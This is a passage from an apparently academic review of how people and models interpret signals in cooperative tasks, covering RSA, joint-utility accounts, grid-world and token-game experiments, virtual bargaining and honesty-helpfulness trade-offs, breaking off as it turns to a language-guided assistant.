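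The accounts differ more when choices are careless. Suppose λ is 0.29, the rough estimate for the students, and the barrier is beside the receiver. The Imagined We gives "circle" a value of 2.0 and "red" a value of 0, so it still favors the right word. After one round of reasoning about walking, the repaired RSA model gives "circle" −0.2 and "red" 0.6, so it favors the wrong one.

It fails because the imagined signaler avoids "circle" when she wants the red circle and now sometimes carelessly says it when she wants the purple one. This makes the word weaker evidence for the red circle, so the receiver gives the red circle a probability of only 70%, just below the 71% "circle" needs to match a word with zero utility. A second round of reasoning gives "circle" the higher utility again, at 1.2 against 0.3.

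People may expect their partners to choose more carefully than they do themselves. But the calculation gives the objection about computation some empirical basis, because if people's choices are as noisy as the students' appeared to be, RSA needs an extra round of recursion to reach an answer that comparing distances gives immediately.

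## What receivers do when the two accounts disagree

A signaler's choice of word shows only how she expects the receiver to interpret it. Stacy and colleagues tested receivers directly, using layouts in which reasoning about words favors one item and joint utility favors another. On average, receivers favored neither account, but that average describes few of them, because most resolved the conflict the same way nearly every time.

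### Three kinds of layout

The receivers were communication students at UCLA who took part online for course credit. On each trial, they saw a grid with three items and stood six steps from the signaler. The instructions described her as intelligent and cooperative, and set the goal of working with her to reach the target in the fewest steps. She was actually a scripted program. Participants could hover over an item to see its distance from each agent, and clicked an item to walk to it.

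Every signal fitted exactly two of the three items. The conditions differed in what could separate those two:

| Condition | Example, with the signal "green" | Which item is favored |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | A green square, a green triangle and another square | The green square, because "triangle" would have identified the triangle |
| Utility | Two green circles and an unrelated item. One circle is 4 steps from the receiver and 2 from the signaler, the other 5 and 9 | The farther circle, because the signaler would have fetched the nearer one herself |
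| Conflict | A green triangle, a green square and another triangle. The green triangle is closer to the signaler, the other two items to the receiver | The green triangle by reasoning about words, the green square by joint utility |

In the Pragmatic and Conflict conditions, the two green items were equally far from the receiver. Each participant completed 20 trials in each condition, plus 20 in which the signaler sent no signal and walked to an item that was closer to her. Those trials gave participants direct evidence that she collected such items herself.

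### Averages near chance, individuals far from it

Stacy and colleagues analyzed data from 51 of the 66 students who took part, excluding those who did not finish, repeatedly failed the instruction quiz or admitted that they had not been serious. These 51 chose an item that did not fit the signal's literal meaning in only 17 of 3,060 trials.

In the Pragmatic condition, receivers chose the pragmatic item 69.8% of the time, clearly more than half. They chose the jointly efficient item 55.9% of the time in the Utility condition and 56.9% in the Conflict condition, neither of which is distinguishable from chance (p = 0.33 and 0.23).

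Most receivers in the Conflict condition chose consistently, although these averages could also have come from people who were guessing. Of the 51 receivers, 39 had a dominant strategy, even after a correction for testing each person separately. That required about 16 choices of the same kind in 20 trials. If everyone had chosen the joint item with a probability of 0.569 on every trial, only one or two people would have been so consistent.

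The reported p value also implies that people's rates of choosing the joint item had a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. The standard deviation would be about 11 points if everyone shared the same underlying rate and differed only by chance, and about 50 if each person either always or never chose the joint item.

A model fitted to the mean would not capture this division. In the Utility example, an Imagined We receiver with a rationality parameter of 4 almost always chooses the farther circle. Lowering the parameter to about 0.08 would make him choose it 55.9% of the time, which matches the average exactly. But the model would then predict that nearly everyone chooses the joint item between 7 and 15 times out of 20, whereas the students' choices were concentrated at the two extremes. The fitted parameter would also imply that people hardly notice distances, when some of them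 seem to have used distances on almost every trial.

The 69.8% in the Pragmatic condition is just as ambiguous. It is equally consistent with identical RSA listeners who attribute a rationality of about 1.9 to the speaker and with a mixed population in which 40% of people always draw the inference and the rest guess.

The difference matters to a signaler because she can learn what to expect from a consistent receiver. Suppose 57% of receivers favor the joint item, the others favor the pragmatic one, and each follows their preference nine times out of ten. After seeing a stranger choose the joint item twice, she can be 99% sure that he favors it. If all receivers instead chose the joint item at the same average rate, she would learn nothing about him by watching.

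### What the consistent receivers were doing

People who chose the joint item in the Utility condition also tended to choose it in the Conflict condition, with a correlation of 0.91. Stacy and colleagues conclude that only some people use joint utility, but that those who do apply it in different situations. Choices in the Pragmatic condition barely predicted choices in the other two, with correlations of 0.03 for Conflict and 0.18 for Utility.

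A simpler rule could also produce the high correlation. In both conditions, the item that joint utility rejects is the one closer to the signaler. Receivers who always avoid items near the signaler will therefore choose the item that joint utility favors in both conditions, while those who assume she means something near her will choose the other item. Neither group has to compare the two agents' distances or consider other words.

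The decision times are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5:

| Condition | Choice | Median decision time (seconds) | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pragmatic | 5.23 | 3.60 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 4.58 | 3.05 |
| Utility | Joint | 2.93 | 4.06 |
| Utility | Individual | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Conflict | Joint | 3.07 | 3.99 |
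| Conflict | Pragmatic | 3.61 | 3.67 |

The Pragmatic and Conflict layouts have the same pattern of features, so the pragmatic choice requires the same inference about words in both. Yet it took 5.23 seconds in the Pragmatic condition and only 3.61 in the Conflict condition, which is faster than the literal choices in the Pragmatic condition. Many of the "pragmatic" choices in the Conflict condition may therefore have come from a quicker rule. If instead only people who found the inference easy relied on it there, they should also have chosen the pragmatic item more often in the Pragmatic condition, but the correlation of 0.03 is no evidence that they did.

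A further condition, in which the two matching items in a Conflict layout are identical, could settle the question. The words would fit both items equally well, so people who still chose the one near the signaler would be responding to its position.

The participants' own accounts don't settle the matter. In a survey after the experiment, 36 of the 51 described a strategy that took the partner into account. Some mentioned distances and others mentioned words the partner had not sent, but Stacy and colleagues don't report whether these descriptions matched the choices. Consistency alone is weak evidence of reasoning, because a simple preference can also produce very consistent answers. When Mayn and Demberg asked players in their reference game to explain particular choices, one player had picked a blue object out of a preference for blue over red.

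Stacy and colleagues also suggest that joint utility is the easier strategy in the Conflict condition, because people made joint choices faster and felt more confident about them. However, most people used only one strategy, so this comparison is largely between two groups, and the joint group may have been quicker and more confident in general. The 12 people without a dominant strategy would allow a fairer comparison, since each of them made both kinds of choice.

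### A word that a rational signaler would not send

In the Conflict condition, saying "green" is a mistake whether the signaler wants the green square or the green triangle, so the receiver also has to judge which mistake is more likely. The signaler could have identified the square by saying "square", and could have walked to the triangle in fewer steps than the receiver.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 8 and all three items are 4 steps from the receiver. The green triangle is 2 steps from the signaler and the green square is 6. If the receiver guesses between the items that a word fits, her options have these values:

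| If the target were | "Green" | Her best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Green triangle | 0 | 6 (walking) |
| Green square | 0 | 4 ("square") |

The signaler gives up more by saying "green" if she wants the triangle than if she wants the square. The repaired RSA receiver, who counts walking among her alternatives, therefore assigns the square a probability of 87% if he assumes she has a rationality of 1. Joint utility gives the same answer.

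The Conflict condition thus compares joint utility with pragmatic reasoning about words alone. A pragmatic receiver who also considers actions would choose the joint item in both the Conflict and Utility conditions. The near-even splits are equally strong evidence against this account and joint utility as descriptions of all receivers.

### What the Utility trials imply

In the Utility condition, no inference about words competed with joint utility. The other circle's only advantage was that it was slightly closer to the receiver, by one step in the example. People still chose it 44% of the time, although the signaler could have reached it in fewer steps and had repeatedly shown that she walked to such items. The 95% confidence interval for joint choices runs from about 44% to 68%, so they could be a moderate majority among students like these, but the interval rules out near-universal use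 of joint utility.

This is a serious problem for the claim that people generally narrow down what a signal means by working out who is responsible for what. It matters less for interpreting Yun and colleagues' signaler experiment, because a receiver who goes to the nearest matching item would probably have understood the optimal word too. The Utility condition is modeled on a task given to 21-month-olds, who were also divided.

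The students who chose the nearer circle may have cared about the shared payoff without asking why the signaler had not gone there herself. Once she has spoken, only the receiver will walk, so only his steps can still count against the shared payoff. If he thinks the two circles are equally likely to be the target, the nearer one is the better choice for both agents. The result doesn't show that the students were selfish, since they earned no more credit for a shorter walk and could reach either circle with one click.

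The adults in the ball-dragging task usually minimized the pair's total effort, but they had no request to interpret. People could therefore take that total into account when they plan actions but not when they interpret requests.

Stacy and colleagues offer two explanations for why receivers made so few joint choices. One is that thinking from one's own position takes less effort, and the task may not have motivated people to do more. This could explain why a receiver would go to the nearest circle in the Utility condition, but it works less well for the Conflict condition, where both matching items were equally far from the receiver.

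The other explanation is that participants had no live partner. They could not complain to the signaler or swap roles with her, and a real partner might have made them think harder about a fair division of work. Only two of the 51 expressed doubt about her helpfulness, and participants rated her performance 3.79 out of 5 on average. They seem to have accepted her as a partner, but that doesn't mean they felt any obligation to her. An experiment with two real players who take turns in each role would test this explanation.

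### Whether the other trials cued people

Stacy and colleagues suspected that the Pragmatic trials had drawn people's attention to a strategy they would not otherwise have used, so they ran a second experiment with only the Conflict trials and the trials in which the signaler walked. They analyzed data from 40 of the 50 students. Joint choices rose to 62.3%, which differs significantly from chance (p = 0.04), and 26 of the 40 students had a dominant strategy. As before, people made joint choices faster than pragmatic ones (3.58 seconds versus 4.20) and were more confident about them.

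The second experiment provides some evidence that joint utility has a modest advantage in these layouts, but little evidence for cueing. Although one result is significant and the other is not, they differ by only 5.4 percentage points. The two p values imply enough variation that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

Even if the gap were real, the change in design would make it hard to interpret. The researchers removed the Utility trials along with the Pragmatic ones, and the Utility trials might have drawn attention to distances. The signaler also walked in half of the remaining trials, compared with a quarter in the first experiment. Participants therefore saw proportionally more evidence that she fetched nearby items herself, which could have increased joint choices without any change in cueing.

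A conference version of the study analyzed 27 people. The workshop paper, which reports the two experiments described here, doesn't cite that version or say whether the samples overlap, so the smaller sample can't count as an independent replication.

### How people settle on a strategy

Studies of ordinary reference games have found similar divisions between people. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, by Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), compares estimates from two of these studies. In Franke and Degen's data, about 30% of listeners interpreted words literally, 56% solved only the simpler problems and 14% also solved the complex ones, which have the same structure as the Pragmatic condition. In Mayn and Demberg's larger sample, the shares were about 34%, 26% and 40%.

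Duff and colleagues argue that these groups may be able to make the same inferences. In their computer model, each player starts with simple strategies and adopts harder ones only if they prove worth the effort. The simplest strategy accepts any object that the word fits. A harder one rejects an object if another available word would also fit it, and the hardest rejects an object if another word would fit only that object. A strategy succeeds if it leaves exactly one object. If it leaves none or several, the model tries another strategy or, if it has reached its limit, guesses.

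In the model, people differ in how strongly failure discourages them from using a strategy and in how long they keep looking before guessing. Duff and colleagues measured both traits in a preregistered experiment and found that they helped explain who made pragmatic choices, though persistence in looking mattered more. Some results did not match the model's numerical predictions, so the evidence is stronger for the general idea that people learn strategies than for this particular version of it.

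The same idea could explain why the grid-world receivers were so consistent. In a Conflict trial, a rule based on distance and a rule based on words each leave a single item, so neither fails in a way that would prompt a person to try something else. After each trial, a box showed who had walked, how far, and to which item. If it did not also show whether that item was the target, participants had no reason to abandon the rule they thought of first. The split would then reflect which rule came to mind first as much as any settled view of cooperation, and telling receivers after each trial whether they had found the target should make many of them switch rules.

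### Dividing the effort of taking a partner's perspective

Working out what a partner sees or would do takes effort, and how much of it is worthwhile depends on how much the partner contributes. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, built this trade-off into an RSA model. Each person gives the partner's perspective a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and chooses the weight that maximizes

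$$U(w) = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid w] - c\,w$$

where *c* is the cost of the effort. If effort is free, a weight of 1 is best. At a cost of 0.2, their simulations put the best weight at 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener.

How much effort a listener should put into considering the speaker's perspective depends on how often he expects her to be ambiguous. Suppose he hears "the tape" and can see a cassette tape and a roll of tape, but knows that the speaker can see only the cassette. If he ignores her perspective, he is right half the time, and if he takes it fully into account, he is always right. Full effort therefore raises his accuracy by 0.5 when her words are ambiguous and by nothing when they are clear. If he expects ambiguity 30% of the time, the average gain is 0.15, so full effort isn't worthwhile if it counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale. He will make mistakes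 with an unusually vague speaker, even though his level of effort was sensible given what he expected.

Hawkins and colleagues tested both sides of this division. In their first experiment, 83 pairs of online participants played a game in which curtains sometimes hid objects from the speaker. When the target's shape was unique among the objects the speaker could see, naming the shape was enough to distinguish it from the others in view. Even then, speakers used an average of 1.3 more words when there were curtains, to guard against objects that only the listener could see.

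The second experiment repeated a well-known study in which listeners often reached for an object that the speaker could not see. This time, some speakers sent the original study's scripted words, such as "tape", and others wrote their own. Across 116 pairs, listeners chose the hidden object in 51% of the critical trials with scripted words and 20% of those with the speakers' own words. The speakers' own descriptions were more specific, so listeners had less need to consider what the speaker could see.

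Listeners' average error rate also fell with practice, from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners put in more effort when the speaker puts in less. But their model also predicted that the gap between scripted and unscripted speakers would shrink, and they found no evidence that it did. General practice with the task could therefore explain the improvement.

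The grid-world receivers also had a scripted partner, and every signal she sent was ambiguous. In the Conflict condition, she said "green" even when another signal would have clearly identified one of the two possible targets. Someone used to cooperative speakers might expect her to have made her meaning easy to find, and so settle for the first plausible reading. The listeners in the curtain game learned immediately when they had moved the wrong object, which gave them a reason to try harder.

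People also differ in how they divide this effort. *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* (Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller, 2020) reanalyzed a task in which the same people acted as speaker and listener, and found that the weight that best described each speaker varied considerably. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that such variation may come from differences in working memory and mental control, which would make the effort easier for some people. Reference games offer little support for this idea so far, as Mayn and Demberg found no clear effect of working memory. No one has yet measured these traits in people who must choose between a reading based on words and one based on distance.

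## When a signal tells the partner what to do

The receivers on the grid knew what "green" meant, but the signal in *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) was a blank white token with no meaning of its own. Students used it to mean "open this box" on some trials and "avoid this box" on others, depending partly on how many boxes the receiver could open. This is hard to explain with RSA, which values a signal by the belief it produces, because the number of boxes the receiver can open doesn't affect what the receiver believes is inside them. Another way to correct RSA is to value a signal by the action it causes.

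### Bananas, scorpions and a blank token

Two players see the same three boxes from opposite sides. Each box holds a banana or a scorpion, and the pair wants to get as many bananas as possible while avoiding scorpions. The signaler can see inside the boxes but can't open them. She moves first and can communicate only by putting tokens on boxes. The receiver, who can't see inside, then opens a box by placing an ax on it.

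Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not which box holds what. Normally both players can see the shadows, so the numbers are common ground. On half of the trials, a wall hides the shadows from the receiver.

When there was one banana and one token, signalers almost always put the token on the banana (95% to 100% of the time). With two bananas, one token and two axes, marking a banana leaves the receiver to guess which of the other boxes holds the second one. If the signaler marks the scorpion instead and the receiver understands, he can open both boxes that hold bananas. Misyak and colleagues call this the odd-one-out signal. It has no advantage when the receiver has only one ax, since the pair can then get only one banana. It is risky when the wall is up, because the receiver doesn't know that there is only one scorpion to mark.

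In the first experiment, 22 students at the University of Warwick played 64 live trials, half in each role, with a new anonymous partner each time. Both players saw what was in the boxes the receiver opened. The second experiment had no live interaction or feedback. Sixteen students produced signals, and 16 others responded to them on a different day.

The key trials all had two bananas and one scorpion:

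| Tokens | Axes | Wall | Marked the scorpion, live | Marked the scorpion, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | No | 91% | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | No | 32% | 38% |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 48% | 23% |

The students didn't need practice to find the odd-one-out signal. In the live experiment, it was the most common choice on the first trial that called for it. In the experiment without feedback, about 72% of participants used it at least once on such trials. Receivers in that experiment were less sure what it meant. With two axes and no wall, they opened both unmarked boxes 45% of the time and the marked box 33% of the time. On the remaining trials they did something else, such as opening only one unmarked box, possibly to hedge.

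The evidence that the token switched back to meaning "banana" when there was one ax is weaker than it looks. A signaler who placed her token at random would mark the scorpion a third of the time, and the one-ax figures of 32% and 38% are close to that. In the live experiment, a marked box held a banana 68% of the time on these trials and an unmarked box 66%, so a receiver who knew only these averages would have gained almost nothing by looking at the token. Individual signalers may have followed a rule, but they didn't all follow the same one.

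### Joint inference

Misyak and colleagues attribute the results to what they call joint inference. Many rules could link tokens to bananas, and the players need to choose the same one. In this account, the players adopt the most sensible rule that both could work out from their common ground and the limits on what each can do. The rule depends on both the signaler's tokens and the receiver's axes, so neither player can find it by considering only their own role.

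Misyak and colleagues cite the wall trials as evidence. A signaler who reasoned only from her own position would use her knowledge that there were two bananas and mark the scorpion even when the receiver couldn't know how many there were. Signalers did this less often when the wall was up, but in the live experiment they still did it 48% of the time. Many of them therefore seem to have used information that wasn't in common ground.

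Oddly, they did so more often with feedback than without it. The live group may have got used to the odd-one-out signal on trials where it worked, then carried it over to trials where it didn't. *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions* found that groups in a similar game developed signals suited to the cases they met early on, then kept using them in new settings where they didn't fit.

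### Virtual bargaining

In a related theory, Misyak and Chater (2014) propose in *Virtual bargaining* that people choose their moves by considering what they would agree to do if they could bargain openly. If the answer is obvious to both people, they can follow the same rule without discussing it.

*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) applies this to the token game. With one banana, the token's three positions can be matched one-to-one with the banana's three possible positions in six ways, all of which convey the same information. Players who could talk beforehand would agree to put the token on the banana, because that rule is simple and works for any number of boxes. With two bananas and two axes, they would agree to mark the scorpion, because that lets them collect both bananas.

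The theory also makes sense of the one-ax trials. Either rule gets the pair one banana, so the imagined negotiators have little reason to prefer one over the other. Chater considers marking a banana the typical choice, but a near-tie would also explain why signalers made different choices.

The wall trials should be easier to settle. Trials with one banana and with two were equally common, so a receiver who can't see the shadows can't tell which he faces. Suppose a banana is worth 1 and a scorpion −1. If the rule is to mark a banana, he opens the marked box and earns 1 for certain. If the rule is to mark the odd one out, the marked box is equally likely to hold a banana or a scorpion, so no choice of boxes earns more than 0 on average. Players who could talk would agree to mark a banana. The 23% in the experiment without feedback is reasonably close to this prediction, but the 48% in the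 live experiment is not.

The partners can use only their common ground in the imagined negotiation. In *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022) explain why with the example of an author who hands a copy of her new book to an acquaintance. He has to decide whether it is a gift or she only wants him to look at it, and she has to predict his decision. If each tries to predict the other, they reason in a circle. They can escape it by asking what anyone with their shared knowledge would conclude. If she signs the book first, it is a gift. If a third person has whispered to him that she is giving copies away, he should still wait for a clearer sign, because his expectation isn't common ground.

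Virtual bargaining doesn't always give the same answer as joint utility. Chater and colleagues describe two people choosing seats at a small seaside restaurant table, where they must sit opposite each other. One pair of seats has a perfect view from one seat and no view from the other, while both seats in the other pair have a partial view. Suppose a perfect view is worth 9, no view is worth 1 and a partial view is worth 4. Joint utility adds the two values, so it favors the unequal pair by 10 to 8. The formal version of virtual bargaining uses Nash bargaining, which multiplies the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they would get nothing without one, the partial views win by 16 to 9. In the token game, both players earn the same amount, so the sum and the product always rank the outcomes in the same order. Therefore, neither the token game nor the grid experiments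 can distinguish the two theories on this point.

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* objects that players have no reason to keep an agreement they never made, since without actual bargaining neither has rational grounds to expect the other to do their part. This is a serious problem if virtual bargaining is supposed to show what rational players should do. It matters less if the theory only describes how people think, because a signaler who expects others to find the same rule may be right. Her expectation would have been reasonable in the live experiment but doubtful in the other, where fewer than half of the receivers' responses fitted the odd-one-out rule.

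A more practical limitation is that the theory doesn't predict how often people will choose each signal. Chater doubts that a general account of how people reach agreements would be any easier to build than an account of human intelligence as a whole. A modeler needs a more specific account to predict that signalers will mark the scorpion 56% of the time with two axes and 38% with one.

### Why RSA can't count the axes

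RSA does give numbers, but it gives the same ones for one ax and for two. To see why, suppose that there are two bananas and one token, that both players can see the shadows, and that the receiver understands whichever rule the signaler is using. A banana is again worth 1 and a scorpion −1:

| Signaler marks | Probability he gives the true arrangement | Value with two axes | Value with one ax |
|---|---|---|---|
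| The scorpion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A banana | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

After a token on the scorpion, the receiver knows what is in every box. After a token on a banana, he knows what is in one box, and the scorpion could be in either of the others. (If he has a second ax, using it is an even gamble that adds nothing on average.)

An RSA signaler considers only the probabilities in the second column. With a rationality parameter of 1, she marks the scorpion, one of the three boxes, half the time, because marking it is twice as informative as marking either banana. Raising the parameter makes her mark it more often, but by the same amount in both cases. The ax doesn't affect her choice because it changes what the receiver can do but not what he believes.

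A signaler who instead values the partner's action uses the last two columns. With two axes, marking the scorpion is worth one banana more than marking either other box, so at a rationality parameter of 1 she marks it 58% of the time. With one ax, all three boxes are worth the same, so she marks the scorpion 33% of the time. In the experiment without feedback, students marked it 56% of the time with two axes and 38% with one. Raising the parameter to 3 changes the predicted rates to 91% and 33%, compared with 91% and 32% in the live experiment.

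The match is very close for such a simple calculation, but the calculation assumes that the receiver understands the token, which is what needs explaining. It also fits the wall trials poorly. If the receiver just opens the marked box on those trials, a signaler with a parameter of 3 would almost never mark the scorpion, but the live signalers marked it on nearly half of them.

### Paternalistic Communication

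Stacy and colleagues (2022) developed a fuller action-based model in *Overloaded Communication as Paternalistic Helping*. It combines RSA with a model of the receiver as an agent who acts on his beliefs and desires. In paternalistic helping, the helper does what she thinks is good for someone, even if it isn't what he wants. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (2021) had already used this idea to model pointing, and traced it to Adam Smith's discussion of empathy. A person can imagine what someone will do given his beliefs, yet keep her own view of whether he should do it.

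The signaler makes two calculations. For the token game, they can be written with *w* for the true contents of the boxes, *w′* for any contents that the receiver considers possible, *s* for a signal and *a* for his choice of boxes. She first predicts what he will do:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta \sum_{w'} P_{CG}(w' \mid s)\, U(a, w')}$$

The subscript in $P_{CG}$ means that she works out his beliefs from common ground. She then chooses a signal by how well the predicted action would turn out:

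$$P(s \mid w) \propto e^{\beta \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, U(a, w)}$$

The utility in her prediction depends on *w′*, because he has to act on what he believes, while the utility in her own choice depends on *w*, because she has seen inside the boxes. The axes matter in both equations, since they determine which actions he can take. The wall affects only the first equation, by changing what they both know.

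Losing an ax lowers the value of marking the scorpion, so these equations predict that signalers will mark it less often with one ax than with two, as the students did. The predicted drop can be smaller than in the simpler calculation, because a receiver who has to infer the token's meaning will sometimes get it wrong. Marking the scorpion is then worth less than a full extra banana, so losing an ax makes less difference.

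As with the receivers on the grid, a model that matches the averages may not describe individuals. In the experiment without feedback, each signaler had four trials with one token, two axes and no wall. If all 16 signalers had the same tendency to mark the scorpion, chance alone would have given their individual rates a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 40 points, and the maximum possible is about 50. So some signalers probably marked the scorpion nearly every time while others rarely did, and a model with a single rationality parameter would not capture that difference.

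The paternalistic model is action-based but not fully joint. Its signaler decides alone which outcome is best, using knowledge that the receiver doesn't have. The signaler in the Imagined We does this too, but she predicts the receiver's action from a plan for both partners, whereas the paternalistic signaler predicts how a separate person will react and picks the signal that gets the reaction she wants.

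In the token game, this makes little difference, because she knows more than he does and they want the same thing. It would matter if she misremembered which box holds the scorpion and he had glimpsed it. The calculation leaves out the possibility that he knows better, so she would still direct him to the wrong box.

### When a useful signal is false

Words have fixed meanings, so a signaler can lie with them, which she can't do with a token on a scorpion. If she cares only about what her partner does, she will say something false whenever that works better. Sumers and colleagues simulated a speaker of this kind, and it told the truth only 36% of the time.

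In fact, their paper distinguishes two speakers who care about actions. One picks the best action $a^*$ in advance and tries to make it as likely as possible. The other, whom they call the combined speaker, tries to maximize the listener's average reward *R*:

$$U_{action}(s) = \ln P(a^* \mid s) \qquad\qquad U_{combined}(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\,R(a, w)$$

If a friend is about to step into a busy street, a speaker with a fixed action in mind might say "Cross after that car passes!" Another might say "Look both ways!", which leaves the decision to the friend and is also useful at the next street. In one simulated choice, the fixed-action speaker got the listener to pick the best object 74% of the time, for an average reward of 0.46. The combined speaker did so only 63% of the time but steered the listener away from the worst object, for an average reward of 0.48.

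Ordinary reference games can't show whether speakers care about the listener's beliefs or his actions. When one object is right and all the others are equally wrong, a listener who believes the right thing also does the right thing, so all three speakers behave identically. The strong RSA results for speakers in those games therefore don't show that people value words by the beliefs they produce.

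Much of the lying in the simulations occurred because speakers considered only the choice at hand. False advice can help with one decision but leave the listener with beliefs that mislead him later. When the combined speaker had to give advice useful for all nine objects instead of the three in front of the listener, she told the truth 53% of the time, and the listener's average reward across different sets of three objects rose from 0.52 to 0.95. A speaker who always chose the best message for all nine objects never lied, and the listener's reward rose to 1.28.

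People seem to care about truth as well as usefulness even within a single decision. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with a signaling game in which true messages could be useless and false ones useful. In the first, people's messages reflected both values rather than either one alone. In the second, the two values conflicted, and people traded them off by degrees instead of always putting the same one first.

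Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write this trade-off as

$$U = \lambda\, U_{helpful} + (1 - \lambda)\, U_{honest}$$

where $U_{honest}$ is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one, and $U_{helpful}$ is the listener's average reward. At a λ of 0 the speaker cares only about truth, and at 1 only about the listener's reward.

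In the version of the game that they describe, the speaker is a guide who helps a tourist pick mushrooms. Suppose the tourist can choose a red spotted mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 or a blue striped one worth −3. He knows nothing about mushrooms and chooses by softmax with a rationality parameter of 3. The guide knows that spots are worth 1 and can send one message:

| Message | True? | Tourist's average reward |
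|---|---|---|
| "Spots are worth 1" | Yes | 0.77 |
| "Spots are worth 2" | No | 0.99 |
| "Red is worth 0" | Yes | −0.67 |

The exaggeration helps because it makes a careless tourist less likely to pick the wrong mushroom. But it adds only 0.22 to his reward, so the guide prefers the plain truth unless λ is above 0.90. If the only true thing she can say is the useless remark about red, she exaggerates when λ is above 0.55.

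The same formula could repair a fault in the RSA model that Yun and colleagues ran. In the earlier example of a Difficult trial, the model's signaler preferred a false word, worth −1, to the better of the true words, worth −1.3. With a term for honesty, the signaler would prefer the true word at any λ below 0.86. The term wouldn't help with the Simple trials, because "red" and "circle" are both true there.

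### When a vague plan is better than a precise one

A signaler who wants her signal to lead to a good action may also have reason to give less information than she could. Yu and Thompson studied this in *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, using a scavenger hunt on a grid in which two players had to collect two items between them. The participant chose one of two plans to send to her partner. Under the specific plan, she would take the item closest to her and he would take the other. The vague plan read, "We each take one item, picking the item that's reasonably close."

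The specific plan leaves no doubt about who goes where, so a signaler who valued only informativeness would always send it. But it can be a bad plan if both items are near her and one is also fairly near her partner, because taking her closest item may leave him with a long walk. The vague plan lets him take the item that suits him and leave her the other, but they may both go for the same item.

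Yu and Thompson put a number on this trade-off. If *C* is the joint cost of an assignment *x* of items to players, the value of a plan is

$$V(plan) = -w_S \sum_x P(x \mid plan)\, C(x) - w_F F$$

where *F* is the expected cost of a failure to coordinate and the two weights set how much each part counts. The specific plan has one possible assignment and no risk of failure. The vague plan has two, and the cheaper one is the more likely reading:

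$$P(\text{she picks first} \mid vague) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k\,(C_{she\ first} - C_{he\ first})}}$$

The published formula reverses the sign of the cost difference, which would make the higher-cost reading more likely and contradict the text. Yu and Thompson scale costs so that the higher-cost assignment has a cost of 1. They set *F* to 0.8 of that cost, *k* to 4 and $w_F$ to 1, and found that a $w_S$ of 14 gave the best fit.

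Suppose the pair needs 10 steps if she picks first and 7 if he does. The model predicts that 77% of the time he will read the vague plan as letting him pick first, and that she will send it 92% of the time. If the step counts are swapped, she sends it only 15% of the time. If both orders take the same number of steps, she sends it 31% of the time, because it risks failure without saving any steps.

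The 40 participants in the first experiment followed this pattern fairly well. They nearly always sent the specific plan when it was best for both players. The odds of their sending the vague plan were about 14 times higher when the specific plan would have taken the pair extra steps and been less fair. When one assignment was fairer and the other took fewer total steps, their choices favored fewer steps. They sent the vague plan much more often if picking first was fairer but took more steps, and mostly sent the specific plan if picking first took fewer steps but was less fair.

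This is better evidence for joint utility than the grid-world experiment on signalers, because the students in that experiment lost money for the receiver's steps as well as their own. Yu and Thompson told participants that their bonus depended on their own steps, and the specific plan always gave participants the item closest to them. Participants still gave up that plan when the alternative was better for the pair. Giving the participant's own steps extra weight, or adding a penalty for unfairness, didn't improve the model's fit, although Yu and Thompson caution that their grids weren't a conclusive test of either.

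The weights are harder to interpret. Yu and Thompson take the large $w_S$ as a sign that people cared much more about the expected cost of a plan than about the risk of a mix-up. But the model has no separate rationality parameter, so a large $w_S$ could also mean that people chose consistently. The fit also doesn't depend much on how the partner reads the vague plan. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average gap between predicted and observed choices was 0.058 for the main model and 0.075 for a model in which the partner is equally likely to read the plan either way.

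Participants interpreted the vague plan much as the main model assumes. Before the main trials, they saw all four ways of assigning the two items and marked those that fitted each plan. When one way of taking an item each was clearly better, they overwhelmingly chose it as the meaning of "reasonably close". When the two were equally good, they often accepted both. They used joint cost more consistently than the grid-world receivers did, but the tasks were quite different. These participants were shown each complete plan, while the grid-world receivers had to think of the signaler's alternatives themselves.

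A second experiment asked 199 people which plan they would recommend to a newcomer who would face the same set of grids. The more grids people had seen where the specific plan worked badly, the more likely they were to recommend the vague plan. Compared with people who had seen only grids where the specific plan worked well, the odds of recommending the vague plan were about 4.5 times higher for those who had seen an even mix and 11.6 times higher for those who had seen mostly bad cases. A vague plan is safer to pass on because the newcomer can adapt it to each grid.

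Participants couldn't write their own plans, and neither experiment offered a specific plan in which the partner picks first. When that would have been the best arrangement, they had to choose between a specific plan that was wrong and a vague one that could turn out right. Many might have preferred to say "you pick first". They also had to send a message, though Yu and Thompson acknowledge that sending none would be a natural comparison. If both players can already see which assignment costs less, as virtual bargaining supposes, the partner might have gone to the same item without a message.

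## AI assistants that interpret instructions through a shared plan

Yu and Thompson gave people finished plans to choose from, but an assistant that hears "Can you pass me the red key?" has to infer the plan behind the words, and there may be three red keys in view. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for such requests called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS assumes that the human has planned for both partners, and it looks for the plan that best explains what she says and does. Newer systems have improved on parts of it, but it shows how the shared-plan account works when the receiver is a machine.

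### From an instruction to an action

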